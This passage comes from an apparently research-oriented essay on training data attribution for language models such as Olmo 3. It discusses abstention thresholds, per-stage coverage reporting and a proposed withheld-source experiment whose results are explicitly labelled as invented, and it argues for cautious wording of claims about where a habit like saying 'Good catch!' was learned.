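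### Returning "no adequate source"

Most attribution methods return the best match they have, though they could instead report that nothing in the corpus explains a behavior well enough. OLMoTrace keeps the most distinctive runs of text in an answer that match the corpus, even if all of them are ordinary. Liu and colleagues explain that it calculates BM25 scores using only the documents it has just retrieved. A high score means that a document stands out from the others retrieved, so a cutoff that works for one answer may not work for another.

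To learn how easily strong-looking matches arise, a researcher could run the same search on 1,000 answers that have nothing to do with corrections, then report where the top score for "Good catch!" falls among their top scores. Barmina and colleagues found that 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers appear in full in Dolma 3, so an exact match for a short, ordinary sentence is almost worthless as evidence of a source. Researchers can correct influence scores in a similar way. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the gradients of nontoxic queries, which removed some of the credit given to function words.

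A look-alike can still score well above the unrelated queries because it is about the right subject. To learn how often this happens, researchers need behaviors of known origin, including some whose sources they have left out of the index. They could set the threshold so that only 5 percent of the behaviors with no source in the index score above it, and return "no adequate source" for anything lower. This takes many examples, because even if none of 20 such behaviors scores above the threshold, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

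Researchers should also report coverage separately for each stage of training. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an index of the pretraining data alone would hold more than 99 percent of the training tokens but nothing from post-training. Reporting 99 percent coverage would be accurate, but very misleading to someone tracing a habit like saying "Good catch!", which the model may have learned in post-training.

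There seems to be little published work on this kind of abstention in training data attribution. Li and colleagues return a ranking for every answer and leave calibrated confidence to future work. Researchers have done more on a neighboring problem, identifying which model produced a text or image:

- Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test whether a pool of candidates contains any true source of a model at all, with a limit on the error rate.
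- Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test whether a text came from a known model or from an unknown source that is distinguishable from it. They prove that errors become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer.
- *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) rejects an image as unknown if its score is below a threshold that 95 percent of images from known generators pass. Images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 still received the name of a known generator with high confidence. Variants of known generators were the hardest to reject.

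The last result is discouraging for the use of proxy corpora, because hidden data often closely resembles public text. The same study had more success with generators unlike the known ones, which suggests that attribution methods might at least detect when a very unusual source is missing.

Thresholds can also fail when the material changes. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. The classifier could return several names or none when uncertain, and its settings were meant to include the right name 95 percent of the time. After another model paraphrased the passages, the classifier gave a single wrong name in only 0.3 percent of cases. After a rewrite in the style of company filings, it gave a single wrong name in 40.8 percent of cases, and in 85.7 percent for the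 worst-affected source. A threshold that works on an open model's behaviors could fail just as badly on a closed-data model.

### A withheld-source experiment

With Olmo 3, researchers can measure how often attribution credits a public text when the true source is missing. A limited search found no published version of the experiment proposed here. The closest work is Li and colleagues' test with anti-documents, but their index always contains the true source.

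The researchers would first choose 20 behaviors that Olmo 3 learned in post-training and 20 that it learned from the web. Xiao and Aranguri found some candidates for the post-training group when they compared OLMo 2 before and after preference optimization. The later version put section titles in bold and wrote longer replies to greetings like "Hi". Olmo 3 might not share these behaviors, so the researchers would have to check that each one is rare at the end of pretraining and common in the finished model, and that retraining without the suspected data reduces it. Each web behavior should already be present at the end of pretraining, and retraining without the suspected web documents should reduce it.

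Choosing behaviors by topic alone would not be enough, because the data can contain a subject without noticeably changing the model's behavior. *Watch the Weights* (2025) sampled 3,000 examples from OLMo's fine-tuning and preference data and found political content in 1.7 to 3.7 percent of them, but its method for detecting what fine-tuning had changed in the model found nothing related to politics.

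The two groups should also contain similar kinds of behavior. If the web group consisted of facts and the post-training group of writing habits, a method might give the second group lower scores because habits are harder to search for. Each group should therefore include both. The post-training group could include a fact such as the model's own name, and the web group could include a habit such as ending a recipe with "Enjoy!"

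Next, the researchers would index only the web pages in the Dolma 3 mix. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours to index the whole mix, which produced a 52-terabyte index. Their search tool is open source and about 19 times as fast as OLMoTrace on that index. Confirming the origins would probably be harder. Ranking all the preference pairs in OLMo 2 for one behavior costs about $30 with Xiao and Aranguri's method, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a model acting as judge. But every confirmation also requires a retraining run. Confirming web documents as origins would be harder still, because removing them means repeating at least part of pretraining, perhaps with a smaller model.

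Each attribution method would then search for the source of all 40 behaviors. A result would count as confident if its top score beat 95 percent of the top scores for unrelated queries. The ideal method would be confident about all 20 web behaviors and none of the others. These results are invented:

| Method | Confident results, web behaviors | Confident results, post-training behaviors |
|---|---|---|
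| Exact matching | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| BM25 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Influence scores | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

With these numbers, a confident result from exact matching or BM25 would be almost no evidence of whether the source was on the web. Of the 32 confident results from exact matching, 17 would be for web behaviors, barely more than expected by chance. But with only 20 behaviors in each group, the true difference between the groups could be from about −15 to +35 percentage points.

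Influence scores would do better. If they could not distinguish the groups at all, a gap as large as 14 to 6 would occur less than 3 percent of the time. Still, their usefulness depends on which behaviors people investigate. Suppose four out of five surprising behaviors come from post-training. A confident result would then point to a behavior that really came from the web only 37 percent of the time:

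$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

The researchers should then add the post-training data to the index and repeat the searches. Suppose the true source ranks first for 7 of the 16 post-training behaviors that BM25 had traced to web text with high confidence. The missing data would explain those seven errors. For the other nine, BM25 would still rank the wrong text first, perhaps because the behavior came from preference judgments or rewards and no document is the source.

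The experiment could also show that the danger is smaller than it seems. If every method consistently gave the post-training behaviors low scores, outsiders could trust a high score much more, at least for models similar to Olmo 3.

### Wording a finding

After searching Dolma and testing both versions of the chatbot, a researcher might write:

> The chatbot learned to say "Good catch!" from programmers' code reviews on the web.

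The evidence supports a more limited statement:

Code reviews are the closest match in Dolma for the chatbot's use of "Good catch!", so text like this could have taught it the phrase. The chatbot uses the phrase in 40 percent of replies to corrections, compared with 2 percent for the base version. Training after the base version probably caused the increase, and Dolma does not contain the data from that training.

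In a table of attribution claims, Matlin and colleagues separate three tasks that the overclaim combines: estimating which data contributed, explaining why it did, and testing what happens when the data changes. They argue that an understandable pattern in the top-ranked documents doesn't establish that the model depends on that pattern. The claim that a model learned "Good catch!" from code reviews is easy to believe without further evidence because code reviews are a plausible source of the phrase.

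To support a causal claim, the company would have to disclose far more than the public summaries that European law requires. Outsiders would need the post-training dialogues, the preference records, the reward signals and the checkpoints between stages. With these, they could find the likely source and retrain the model several times with and without it, keeping everything else the same. The company could also run this test itself and publish the results. The finding might then read:

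Removing 4,000 commissioned dialogues from fine-tuning reduced "Good catch!" from 40 to 6 percent of replies to corrections, and the reduction was similar in five repeated runs.

This would show how those dialogues affected that model. To show the same for code reviews, the company would have to remove them from the pretraining data and retrain the model.
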